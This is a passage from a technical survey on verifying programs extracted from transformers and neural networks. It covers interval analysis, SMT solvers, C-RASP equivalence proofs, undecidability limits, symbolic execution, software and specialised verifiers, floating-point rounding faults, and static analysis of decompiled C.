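This works because the right answer is just the count. No one knows a similarly simple formula for the 96 components of the frequency-ranking program. A programmer could replace them all with a few lines of Python that rank the tokens correctly, but the network would still give the wrong answer.

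## What can static analysis and solvers establish about extracted code?

Unlike tests and debuggers, static analysis and solvers can cover a large domain without running the program on every input, and for some programs they can cover inputs of every length. The simplest methods need little more than the program's text.

### Data flow, slices and unreachable branches

*Data-flow analysis* works out which values each statement uses and where those values come from. It is easy to do on a Transformer Program because the program's components read named variables and never overwrite them. Friedman and colleagues used this kind of analysis to find out how often the heads in each layer copy tokens and how often they copy the outputs of earlier components.

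A *slice* keeps only the lines that can affect a chosen value. In the first frequency-ranking program, which has 2,145 lines, the slice for `count_of_4` consists of one matching function, one select statement, one aggregate statement and the inputs they read. A slice for the final answer removes very little, because the classifier adds up contributions from all the variables. Slicing doesn't show how much each line matters. Unlike the pruning that produces short D-RASP programs, slicing can't change the chosen value.

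Static analysis can also find branches that no input reaches. Friedman and colleagues' conversion script deletes such branches to shorten its programs. Whether a branch is reachable depends on the declared domain. If lists have at most seven tokens, a branch for a count of eight is unreachable and can be deleted safely, but the deletion might change the program's output if someone later runs it on longer lists.

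### Intervals

*Abstract interpretation* runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. Each operation gets a rule that takes a description of its possible inputs and returns a description that covers all its possible outputs. *Interval analysis*, which found the bug in `count_at`, is a simple case in which each description is a lowest and a highest value.

Lee and colleagues found the histogram program's missing label with a solver, but intervals would also have exposed it. The calculation below is an illustration and not one of their results. With clearer names, the relevant part of the program is:

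```python
pattern = select(tokens, tokens, same_token)
count = aggregate_sum(pattern, ones)
answer = labels[scores.argmax()]
```

For lists of seven tokens, the analysis gives these ranges at each position:

| Value | Reason | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of `pattern` | Two tokens match or they don't | 0 to 1 |
| `count` | The sum has seven such terms | 0 to 7 |
| `answer` | The weight file lists these labels | 1 to 6 |

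The range for `count` includes 7, but there is no label for 7, so the analysis produces a warning without running the program. That range doesn't prove that any list reaches 7, but the range for `answer` is enough to show that the program violates its specification, because the program can never answer 7 and the specification requires 7 for seven equal tokens.

The analysis needs the separate file of classifier weights as well as the Python file, because the labels appear only as column headings in the weights file. The program puts a start marker before the list. A cruder analysis that allowed the marker to match a token would give the count a range of 0 to 8.

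Comparing ranges with labels would not find every histogram bug. The second histogram network had a label for 6 but still failed on 36 lists in which a token appeared six times. To find those failures, the analysis would have to track the classifier's scores, and intervals are much less effective for that.

Interval analysis would raise a false alarm on the retrained histogram program because it treats related values as if they could vary separately. On seven 4s, the program correctly answers 7, which beats 6 by 13.39 points at the first position. The counts at all seven positions sum to 49, and that sum contributes 89.76 points to the lead. Interval analysis bounds each count between 0 and 7, so it gives the sum a range of 0 to 49. If everything else stays fixed, the lead then ranges from −76.37 to 13.39, and the analysis can't prove that 7 wins. But if one position has a count of 7, all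 seven do, so the sum must be 49.

One remedy is to split the inputs into cases and calculate separate intervals for each, as *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* does for its networks on graphs. Researchers also apply abstract interpretation directly to transformers, without extracting code. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, report tighter intervals than earlier methods, with a larger advantage in deeper networks. Looseness tends to build up with depth because each layer starts from the ranges the previous layer produced.

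### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver can keep track of the relationships that intervals lose. As with `count_at`, the constraints describe the program's computation and include the *negated specification*, which says that the program gives a wrong answer. For a histogram program $P$ on seven tokens drawn from six symbols, the solver has to satisfy

$$t_1, \dots, t_7 \in \{0, \dots, 5\}, \qquad a = P(t_1, \dots, t_7), \qquad a_i \neq \sum_{j=1}^{7} [t_j = t_i] \;\text{ for some } i$$

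Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $a_i$ is the program's answer at position $i$, and the square bracket is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the true count.

The middle constraint represents the whole program. An attention head becomes a set of conditions on which tokens match, an MLP becomes a table of if-then rules, and the final choice becomes a set of comparisons between weighted sums. Each part is easy to express as constraints, but a frequency-ranking program has 96 heads and MLPs, and every head compares many pairs of positions.

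Lee and colleagues used an existing tool, the Transformer Program Verification framework, which does this translation for the solver Z3. The framework rebuilds the hard model from its weights and encodes the result. It loads the extracted Python separately. It makes one query for each input length. For sorting, the specification requires the output to contain the same tokens as the input, each the same number of times, in ascending order.

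A counterexample that Z3 returns is *spurious* if the Python program gives the right answer on it. The framework excludes each spurious counterexample and queries Z3 for another, up to twenty times. If it reaches that limit or runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

Running the Python catches false alarms but can't reveal missed bugs. If the constraints give the right answer for some list and the Python gives a wrong one, Z3 won't propose that list, so nobody runs it. Results can also differ slightly because solvers usually work with exact numbers while networks round. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* limits its proofs to exact arithmetic for this reason. Rounding could matter when two scores are very close, as in the retrained frequency-ranking program, where the top two answers' scores were only 0.005 apart.

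### What the solver cost

The slowest check that Lee and colleagues describe is for double histogram. Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out a counterexample among inputs of length seven, which have six ordinary tokens plus the start marker. At length eight, it hadn't finished after eight hours. The researchers then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no failures.

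There are 46,656 inputs of length seven, so the solver spent an average of about an eighth of a second on each. At the same rate, length eight would have taken nearly ten hours, so the eight-hour attempt doesn't show that the solver's time was growing faster than the number of inputs. Still, the solver had no clear advantage over simply running the program on every input. Lee and colleagues caution that the solving time for one program and one encoding doesn't establish how solving time grows in general.

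The solver was more useful for finding failures. On Dyck-2, where exhaustive testing is much less practical, it found a string that a two-layer program mislabels. The solver timed out on a six-layer program for the same task, but ordinary testing found a failure.

The proofs of correctness relied mostly on exhaustive runs. For domains this small, a solver is best seen as a way to search for counterexamples.

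### Proofs for inputs of every length

The checks described so far each cover one input length, so they can't show that a program works on all lengths. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) proves such results for programs in C-RASP (Counting RASP), a variant of RASP in which each rule gives a whole number or a true-or-false value. Its central operation, `#`, counts the positions so far where a condition holds. Rules can add, subtract and compare these counts.

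This C-RASP program decides whether a string of square brackets is balanced:

```text
opens    := #( [ )
closes   := #( ] )
violated := opens < closes
balanced := (#(violated) = 0) and (opens = closes)
```

The program evaluates all four rules at every position and accepts the string if the last rule is true at the end. For the string `[ ] ] [`, the values are:

| Bracket | `opens` | `closes` | `violated` | Violations so far | `balanced` |
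|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| `]` | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| `]` | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 | no |
| `[` | 2 | 2 | no | 1 | no |

The string has two brackets of each kind, but the third is a closing bracket with no earlier opening bracket to match. The program records this because it counts violations as well as brackets.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language designed for embedded systems. In Lustre, every variable is a stream with one value per time step, and `pre` gives its value at the previous step. The symbol `->` supplies a value for the first step, when there is no previous one. With 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, and with clearer names, the program becomes:

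```text
opens    = (0 -> pre(opens)) + (if input = 0 then 1 else 0);
closes   = (0 -> pre(closes)) + (if input = 1 then 1 else 0);
violated = opens < closes;
bad      = (0 -> pre(bad)) + (if violated then 1 else 0);
balanced = (bad = 0) and (opens = closes);
```

Each count has become a running total. Because Lustre streams never end, the full translation marks the end of the string with one symbol and fills the rest of the stream with another. It also adds a rule that checks whether these symbols are in the right places.

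A *model checker* called Kind 2 then tries to prove properties of the Lustre program. To check whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings, Jiang and colleagues give both the same input stream and require their outputs to agree whenever the end marker arrives. If the outputs can differ, Kind 2 returns a stream that makes them differ, and this stream can be translated back into a counterexample string.

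A proof can cover every length because the program does the same thing at each step. The usual method is to look for an *invariant*, a statement about the variables that holds at the first step and continues to hold after every later one. If $I$ is the invariant and the program moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when it reads a token, the solver must prove that

$$\text{first}(s) \Rightarrow I(s), \qquad I(s) \wedge \text{step}(s, s') \Rightarrow I(s'), \qquad I(s) \Rightarrow \text{property}(s)$$

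None of these formulas includes the length of the string. Suppose a second program keeps a single variable, `depth`, which goes up by 1 for each opening bracket and down by 1 for each closing one, and counts a violation whenever `depth` is negative. A suitable invariant is that `depth` equals `opens - closes` and that both programs have counted the same number of violations. This is true at the first step, and each later bracket changes both sides by the same amount, so the programs always agree. Finding an invariant is the hard part, and a model checker may run out of time even when the property is true.

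### Eighteen benchmark programs

Jiang and colleagues used these proofs to make programs smaller. Their method starts from a reference program and searches for a simpler one by making random changes to its rules. Kind 2 checks whether each candidate accepts the same strings as the reference. If a candidate doesn't, the method adds the counterexample to the examples that guide the search. Within a 300-second limit, the method found a smaller program and proved it equivalent for 15 of the 18 benchmark languages. For these 15, the proofs and failed checks took 10 to 91 seconds per language.

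The three exceptions were two languages of nested brackets, with maximum depths of 3 and 12, and one in which certain letters must appear in a given order. The method found no fully correct program for these in time, so they don't show whether Kind 2 could have checked one.

In a second experiment, the researchers supplied labelled examples and a partial specification. The new program had to fit every example and accept only strings that the specification allowed. This worked for 11 of the 18 languages.

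The proofs gave assurance that scores on sampled strings could not. When Jiang and colleagues used only examples to search for programs, the program for brackets nested at most two deep classified all the held-out strings correctly but misclassified two of its 800 training strings.

However, an equivalence proof doesn't catch errors in the reference program. The paper's appendix describes one language as the strings with at least as many `a`s as `b`s, but the program printed for it accepts a string when the number of `a`s is *at most* the number of `b`s. Another program is supposed to accept strings that contain an `a`, but as printed it looks for a `b`. Both programs reject the string `a`, which fits both descriptions. These may be slips in the appendix, but Kind 2 could prove a smaller program equivalent to either one without exposing the mismatch. A slice would reveal the second mismatch,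 because it would show that the rule that counts `a`s has no effect on the output.

### From extracted programs to C-RASP

People wrote the reference programs and the search produced the smaller ones, so none of the 18 programs came from a trained network. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on many of the same languages, but only for comparison. One language consists of the strings without any `b`s, which a C-RASP program can recognise with three rules. A transformer trained on it scored 97.9% at lengths up to 50 and 84.7% at lengths from 101 to 150. A proof about the three rules doesn't apply to that transformer.

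D-RASP, the language that Huang and colleagues use for decompiled transformers, could provide a link. They prove that a certain class of D-RASP programs computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP. A program belongs to this class if it meets three conditions:

- It doesn't use the variable that holds position numbers.
- Every number in its `select` tables and its output tables is either minus infinity or the logarithm of a positive fraction.
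- It rounds the results of `aggregate` and of the operations on single positions to a fixed number of bits.

The second condition looks odd, but it turns attention into counting. `aggregate` raises $e$ to the power of each score before averaging, so a score of $\log q$ gives a position a weight of $q$, and a score of minus infinity gives it a weight of zero. Suppose that every `a` has a score of $\log 3$ and every `b` has a score of $\log 1$. The share of attention on the `a`s is then

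$$\frac{3 \cdot \#a}{3 \cdot \#a + \#b}$$

which is at least one half exactly when $3 \cdot \#a \geq \#b$. Leaving rounding aside, a question about attention has become a comparison of counts, which C-RASP can express.

Extracted programs don't necessarily meet these conditions. The program for finding the most frequent character uses each character's share of the string as its logit. If the output table does this with entries of exactly 1, it violates the second condition, because 1 is the logarithm of $e$, which is not a fraction. Replacing each 1 with $\log 2$ would fix this without changing which character has the highest logit. The copying program is harder to bring into the class because it has to find the previous position. Jiang and colleagues' version of C-RASP can refer to positions a fixed distance back, so it might express the program, but the theorem does not cover that case.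 The sorting program's tables contain learned decimals, and rounding those to logarithms of fractions could change its answers.

### What no algorithm can decide

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is undecidable whether a given C-RASP program accepts any string at all, even though C-RASP has no data-dependent loops. Every algorithm for this problem therefore gives a wrong answer or never finishes on some programs. Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is also undecidable, since that includes comparing a program with one that rejects everything.

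The proof shows that C-RASP can multiply, although it only adds, subtracts and compares counts. Take the string `xx zzyZZY zzyZZY`, with spaces added for readability. It has two `x`s, two `y`s and four `z`s. A C-RASP program can require the following:

- The letters appear in the order shown, with `y` and `Y` alternating.
- At every `y`, the number of `z`s minus the number of `Z`s equals the number of `x`s.
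- At every `Y`, the numbers of `z`s and `Z`s are equal.

Each block must then contain as many `z`s as there are `x`s in the whole string. There is one block for every `y`, so the number of `z`s is the number of `x`s times the number of `y`s.

Yang and colleagues can turn any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients into a C-RASP program by joining such strings together. The program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in the natural numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, so no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one string.

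The proof needs only programs of depth two, which count the positions where a condition on other counts holds. The balanced-bracket program already does this when it counts violations. Kind 2 can still succeed on many such programs, including that one, because undecidability only rules out a method that works on every program.

The result also limits what testing can establish. No formula can give, from the sizes of two C-RASP programs, a length such that any difference between them must show up on some string no longer than that. If one existed, testing every string up to that length would settle whether the programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do in general. Earlier work had found such a formula for programs of depth one.

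A formula for the necessary length also exists if programs can't subtract counts, and so can count only up to fixed thresholds. Yang and colleagues show that these programs match transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, including inside attention. The necessary length can still be exponential in the program's size. For example, a program that accepts only the string of $2^{30}$ `a`s is short, because the number takes 31 binary digits to write, but that string has over a billion letters.

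*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shortens such strings by writing repeated parts as powers. The necessary length then becomes polynomial, but identifying a program can still require exponentially many examples.

### Limits for transformers themselves

Analysing a network directly doesn't avoid these limits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a transformer accepts any input at all. Many checks reduce to this question. To verify that a network accepts only messages in which every key is followed by a value, for example, you ask whether it accepts any message that breaks the rule. Their results depend on the network's arithmetic and on the length of the input:

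| Arithmetic | Input length | Can an algorithm always decide? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited precision | Any | No | — |
| Precision that grows slowly with input length | Any | No | — |
| Any computable kind | At most $n$ | Yes | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits | Any | Yes | At least NEXPTIME-hard |

NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but every known algorithm for finding them takes exponential time in the worst case. NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder, and their worst cases are impractical to solve even at modest sizes. The third row has two entries because difficulty is measured against the size of the question. A limit of a million tokens takes seven digits to write, so the inputs can be much longer than the question. If the limit is written as a million tally marks, the problem is NP-complete.

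The undecidable cases in the table use position numbers, but leaving those out doesn't guarantee decidability. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability for a very simple kind of transformer that has no position information and lets every position attend to every other.

Real networks run with a fixed number of bits, so the last row is the most relevant to them. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) covers two such cases, transformers whose heads each attend to a single position and the version of RASP whose only values are true and false. In both, deciding whether any string at all is accepted is *EXPSPACE-complete*, which means that the worst cases need exponential memory and, under standard assumptions, doubly exponential time.

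The difficulty comes from small programs that accept only very long strings. One example program from Bergsträßer and colleagues requires the input to list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a letter and a `#`. An attention operation finds the previous `#`, so the program can check that each number is one more than the last. The shortest accepted string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. A tester who tried every shorter string would see only rejections. With 20-bit numbers, the program would be only slightly larger, but its shortest accepted string would have about 23 million symbols. A more elaborate construction makes the shortest accepted string's length doubly exponential.

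These results describe the worst cases, and programs extracted so far are unlikely to contain such large counters. The Transformer Programs discussed earlier accept at most about 16 tokens, so any question about them can in principle be answered by running every possible input. The results matter more for D-RASP programs, which are meant to explain behaviour at any length. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, since those might be easier to verify.

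## Why not analyse code that writes out the network's arithmetic exactly?

A proof about an extracted program is useful only to the extent that the program matches its network. One way to get a much closer match is to write out the network's own multiplications and additions in C or Python instead of looking for a readable algorithm. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) used the existing tools onnx2c and keras2c to turn networks into plain C files automatically.

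Code like this performs the same arithmetic as the network, so any differences in output come from rounding. But it is no easier to read than the weights. In one of the C files, a breakpoint after a single layer would show 168 unlabelled numbers. Static analysis and solvers work without readable names, so they seem better suited to such code than a debugger.

### Paths through a two-neuron network

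Take a network with one input and two ReLU neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 6)$$

In code, each ReLU becomes an `if` statement:

```c
float network(float x) {
    float h1 = x;
    float h2 = x - 6;
    if (h1 < 0) h1 = 0;
    if (h2 < 0) h2 = 0;
    return h1 - h2;
}
```

*Symbolic execution* runs a program on an unknown input instead of a particular number. At each `if`, it follows both branches and records the condition for each. This function has two `if` statements and therefore four paths:

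| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs that take this path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | $x < 0$ | $0$ |
| On | Off | $0 \le x < 6$ | $x$ |
| On | On | $x \ge 6$ | $x - (x - 6) = 6$ |
| Off | On | None | – |

The last path is impossible because no number is both below 0 and at least 6. If $x$ is a count, the other three paths show that the network computes the cap from `count_at`.

A trained network might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 6)$ as $0.25\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x - 3)$, since multiplying a neuron's value by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the output. Symbolic execution produces the same formulas for both versions, so it removes some of the arbitrary choices that make weights hard to read.

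Code that writes out the arithmetic exactly is hard to analyse because it has so many paths. Each ReLU adds one `if` statement but can double the number of paths, so $n$ ReLUs can give as many as $2^n$. For 20 ReLUs, the maximum is 1,048,576. For the 2,048 ReLUs in one MLP layer of the original transformer, at a single position, the maximum has 617 digits.

Many of these paths are impossible. In a network with one input and one layer, 20 ReLUs can switch on or off at only 20 points, which divide the inputs into at most 21 intervals. Networks with more inputs and more layers can divide their inputs into far more regions.

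### Splitting a network into linear regions

*Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022) applies this method to networks built from linear steps and ReLUs. All inputs that take the same path form a *linear region*, in which the output is a single linear function of the input. The paper arranges these regions in a decision tree, where each branch tests a weighted sum of the input values.

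Their worked example has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and seven ReLUs in two layers. These could give 128 paths, but the tree has only 13 leaves once they remove the impossible paths. For $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, the tree leads to the formula $3a + 2b - 16$, which gives 2, the same as the network's output.

In exact arithmetic, the tree gives the same output as the network for every input. Rounding could cause small differences, because the tree merges several layers into one formula. The main problem is the tree's size, because the number of regions tends to grow exponentially. Schlüter and Nolte therefore consider a full tree infeasible for most networks of interest, which have at least 100 neurons. They suggest building only part of it, by following selected paths or by stopping partway through the network.

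Even a full tree would not be a readable algorithm. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) gives three reasons why the values inside a trained network are hard to understand: they are distributed over many neurons, non-linear, and "sub-symbolic", meaning roughly that they don't correspond to concepts a person would name. The tree removes the first two problems but not the third. If a network counts tokens, its tree is a long list of cases with weighted sums, and the reader still has to work out that together they count tokens.

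The method also fails on ordinary attention. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input, so the output isn't a linear function of the input even along a single path.

*NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021), an earlier tool, explores only part of a network. It translates image classifiers into Java and analyses them with Symbolic PathFinder, an existing symbolic execution tool for Java. The researchers demonstrated it on a 784-pixel image of an 8, treating one pixel as unknown and searching for a value that would change the network's answer. After 54 seconds, the tool found that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 changed the answer to 9.

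Trying all 256 whole-number values of the pixel would have been quicker in this case. The Java code classified 100 images in 0.2 seconds, so 256 would have taken about half a second. Symbolic execution is more useful when several pixels are unknown, because there are soon too many combinations to test. But Usman and colleagues expect that treating every pixel as unknown would not scale.

### General-purpose verifiers on C code

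*Software verifiers* try to prove that a program never reaches an error, or to find an input that makes it reach one. Many combine symbolic execution with solvers and other kinds of analysis. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on neural network code.

The benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, consists of 912 C programs, of which 450 satisfy their specification ("safe") and 462 violate it ("unsafe"). The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program declares its inputs as unknown numbers within some range, runs the network code, and calls an error function if the output violates the specification.

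The researchers needed to know the right answers in advance. For functions of a single number, they ran the code on every possible 32-bit input. For other programs, the way the program was built guarantees the answer. One group of networks encodes logical formulas, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment of true and false values makes the formula true. For example, when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$".

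Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. Manino and colleagues used the versions and settings that the tools' developers had submitted to the 2024 SV-COMP, an annual software verification competition.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Timed out | Out of memory | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 80 | 340 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 539 | 211 | 0 |
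| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 243 | 292 | 180 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 482 | 58 | 313 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 292 | 265 | 318 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 754 | 1 | 109 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 390 | 152 | 361 |

CBMC reports timeouts as errors, so its timeouts appear in the last column. On average, the verifiers answered correctly on about 11% of the programs and incorrectly on about 3%. CBMC solved the most programs, but a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, and it proved only 66 of the 450 safe programs correct. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory on 750 programs.

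Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms. Many arose because the verifier had no exact model of what a mathematical function returns. CBMC seems to let most such functions return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for a cosine. When the researchers supplied C code for these functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25, and its correct answers fell from 371 to 354.

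When a verifier reports a counterexample, running the C code on that input shows whether the report is a false alarm, and Lee and colleagues checked counterexamples this way. PeSCo's ten wrong answers are more serious because they are missed bugs.

On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the programs that contain a single layer handling 2 to 10 numbers, but under 10% of the programs in every category of whole networks. The largest category has 296 programs based on networks trained for control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other seven verifiers solved none. No verifier solved any of the 35 programs based on networks that estimate how systems such as aircraft and robots are likely to move.

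Newer versions aren't consistently better. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 programs but missed ten bugs. Its 2026 version gave no wrong answers but solved only 114.

### Verifiers built for neural networks

Specialised verifiers, which read a network as layers and weights instead of as C code, do much better. Like interval analysis, the leading ones calculate upper and lower limits for each neuron, but they express the limits as linear formulas, which preserve some of the relationships between values that intervals lose. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier picks a ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and calculates tighter limits for each. It stops splitting a case once the limits settle it, so a single calculation can cover a vast number of paths.

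*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results for these tools. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%) and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved and no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

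α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, roughly 800 times as many as the largest network in the C benchmark. Harder problems remain, though. On a set of 60 that deliberately included difficult ones, the best tool solved 38.

The competition and the C benchmark contain different problems, so their totals aren't directly comparable. But both include networks that encode logical formulas, built using a construction that Manino proposed for both. In the competition, four verifiers solved all 100 of these problems, with an average limit of about 100 seconds per problem. On the 96 C programs, CBMC was right about 41 and wrong about 24, ESBMC solved 16, and the other six verifiers together solved one. The formulas differ, and the largest have 100 variables in the competition and 144 in the C benchmark, but these differences are unlikely to explain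 such a large gap.

The control and motion networks allow a closer comparison, because Manino and colleagues converted them from problems in the 2022 competition. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists times for individual problems, and several specialised verifiers solved many of the problems in under two seconds. The C verifiers had 15 minutes per problem and mostly failed on the same networks.

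### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The specialised verifiers may also solve an easier problem. Most of them prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic, whereas computers use *floating-point numbers*, which have limited precision, and round the result of each operation. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0 in the common 32-bit format, which can't represent 16,777,217, but equals 1 in the 64-bit format. The order of operations also matters, since 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 equals 1 in both formats.

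Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The SoftSign function, $x/(|x| + 1)$, should never decrease as $x$ increases, but Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.00000286$. This happens because the gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers double at 16, so the sum has to be rounded up when 1 is added to the second input. The denominator is then slightly too large and the result slightly too small. A verifier that models the C code's arithmetic can find this fault, but a proof in exact arithmetic would not reveal it.

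This error is tiny, but in *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that rounding can have much larger effects. They built networks for recognising handwritten digits whose behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of the additions. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same kind of hardware when the computer processed ten images at a time instead of one.

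Szász and colleagues then ran verifiers that are supposed to be sound, and all of them missed the fault in the precision-dependent network and in the hardest of the order-dependent ones. A verifier can be sound for exact arithmetic and still miss these faults, because the computer running the network doesn't use exact arithmetic.

These networks were designed to fail, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Manino and colleagues provide some evidence about ordinary networks. For 208 of the control and motion problems, verifiers had found counterexamples in the 2022 competition. When the researchers ran these on the C versions, the counterexamples no longer worked for only two problems, which they discarded. This suggests that bugs found in exact arithmetic usually carry over to the code. It is weaker evidence that proofs carry over, because the researchers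 had to trust the competition's verdicts on the safe problems in these two categories.

Rounding also complicates the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers ran each counterexample in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output missed the required condition by up to 0.0001 still earned points but no longer counted against another tool's proof.

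Writing out the arithmetic reduces the fidelity problem to differences in rounding. Szász and colleagues point out that the bounds a verifier computes can be sound for a real system if the system always adds in the same order and the verifier matches its order, precision and rounding. C code specifies much of this, but the C standard leaves some rounding details to the compiler and hardware. A proof that models these details applies directly to a microcontroller running the C code, but if the network runs in PyTorch on a graphics processor, the C code is only a very close approximation of it.

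### Which properties suit this approach

Exact arithmetic is enough when the specification mentions only inputs and outputs. The best-known example is *local robustness*, which requires a classifier to give every input $x$ near a chosen input $c$ the same label:

$$\|x - c\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(c)$$

Limits on a network's outputs are another example, such as a rule that a controller must keep a system within safe bounds. A specialised verifier is usually the better choice for both kinds of property. Verifiers that work on the C code are more useful for numerical faults like the one in SoftSign, but are currently practical mainly for single layers and very small networks.

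A specification can cover only a tiny region of the network's inputs. In one competition benchmark, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. "Sorts every list correctly" is much broader because it covers every possible input. Specialised verifiers can sometimes handle broad requirements too. Three of them solved all 12 problems in a set about control networks, where the property must hold for every state within fixed bounds. However, each state consists of only two to six numbers.

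Other questions need the structure that decompilation tries to recover. A verifier could in principle find from the arithmetic alone that the histogram network gets seven 4s wrong, but it could not identify the missing label as the cause. These verifiers also can't produce proofs that cover inputs of every length, like those for C-RASP programs, because they take a network with a fixed number of inputs.

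## How well do these tools work on decompiled ordinary software?

Security analysts who don't have a program's source also have to choose between exact code and readable code. They can analyse the program's *binary*, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs, or decompile the binary into C and use tools designed for source code. Researchers can measure what decompilation changes by choosing programs whose source is available and comparing that source with the decompiled code.

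### Static analysers on decompiled C

*The Convergence of Source Code and Binary Vulnerability Discovery* (Mantovani, Compagna and colleagues, 2022) tested eight static analysers on ten known bugs in nine applications of about 4,000 to 2.1 million lines. The analysers ran first on the source code, then on the output of three decompilers, Hex-Rays, Ghidra and RetDec. They made 42 detections on the source code, counting each bug once for every analyser that found it. For decompiled code, a detection counted if the analyser found the bug in at least one decompiler's output.

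The total fell from 42 detections to 30 (71%). Two of the 30 were new, so only 28 of the original detections (67%) remained. Together, though, the analysers still found all ten bugs. Both new detections were of a bug in Wireshark that frees the same memory twice. The bug is spread over three functions in the source, but the compiler had merged them into one, which made the bug easier to find.

False alarms rose by 232% on average. On Wireshark, one analyser's false alarms rose from 3,113 to 20,548. Mantovani and colleagues mark 12 of the 30 detections as having excessive false alarms. An analyser that flags most of a program's buffer operations will probably flag the faulty one too, so the total of 30 overstates how useful the detections are.

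The results also depended on a lot of manual work. Five of the analysers need code that compiles, which none of the decompilers produced. Repairs took 90 minutes to 8 hours per application, except for the two largest, where the researchers gave up after 24 hours each and inserted the repaired functions around the bug into the original source.

To explain the differences, they edited the decompiled code step by step to make it more like the source, until a missed bug reappeared or a false alarm went away. Many false alarms came from lost buffer sizes. Where the source declares a fixed-size array, the decompiled code may have only a pointer, so a safe write looks as if it could overflow.

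One of the missed bugs was in `file`, a program that identifies file types. Leaving out some other conditions, the source does this:

```c
if (size >= 4 || size <= 20) {
    uint8_t desc[20];
    memcpy(desc, input, size);
}
```

The `||` ("or") should be `&&` ("and"). Every number is either at least 4 or at most 20, so the check always passes, and a size above 20 overflows the buffer. Some analysers found the bug in the original source because they flagged the pointless check. The compiler deletes a check that always passes, so the decompiler couldn't recover it from the binary. The decompiled code still contained the overflow, but without the check, two analysers missed it. With more aggressive compiler optimisation, no analyser found this bug.

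In a bachelor's thesis, *Comparing SAST-Tools and Code Property Graphs and their Application to Vulnerability Analysis*, Nguyen (2025) tested newer analysers on the same ten bugs. On average, an analyser found 57% of the bugs in the source, 31% in Ghidra's output and 14% in RetDec's. The analysers therefore found about 55% as many bugs in Ghidra's output as in the source, a lower share than in the original study. This doesn't show that decompilers have got worse, because Nguyen used a different set of analysers and scored each decompiler separately. Some of the old search rules also no longer worked, and 43% of the code that Mantovani and colleagues had repaired no longer compiled.

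### Does decompiled code behave like the binary?

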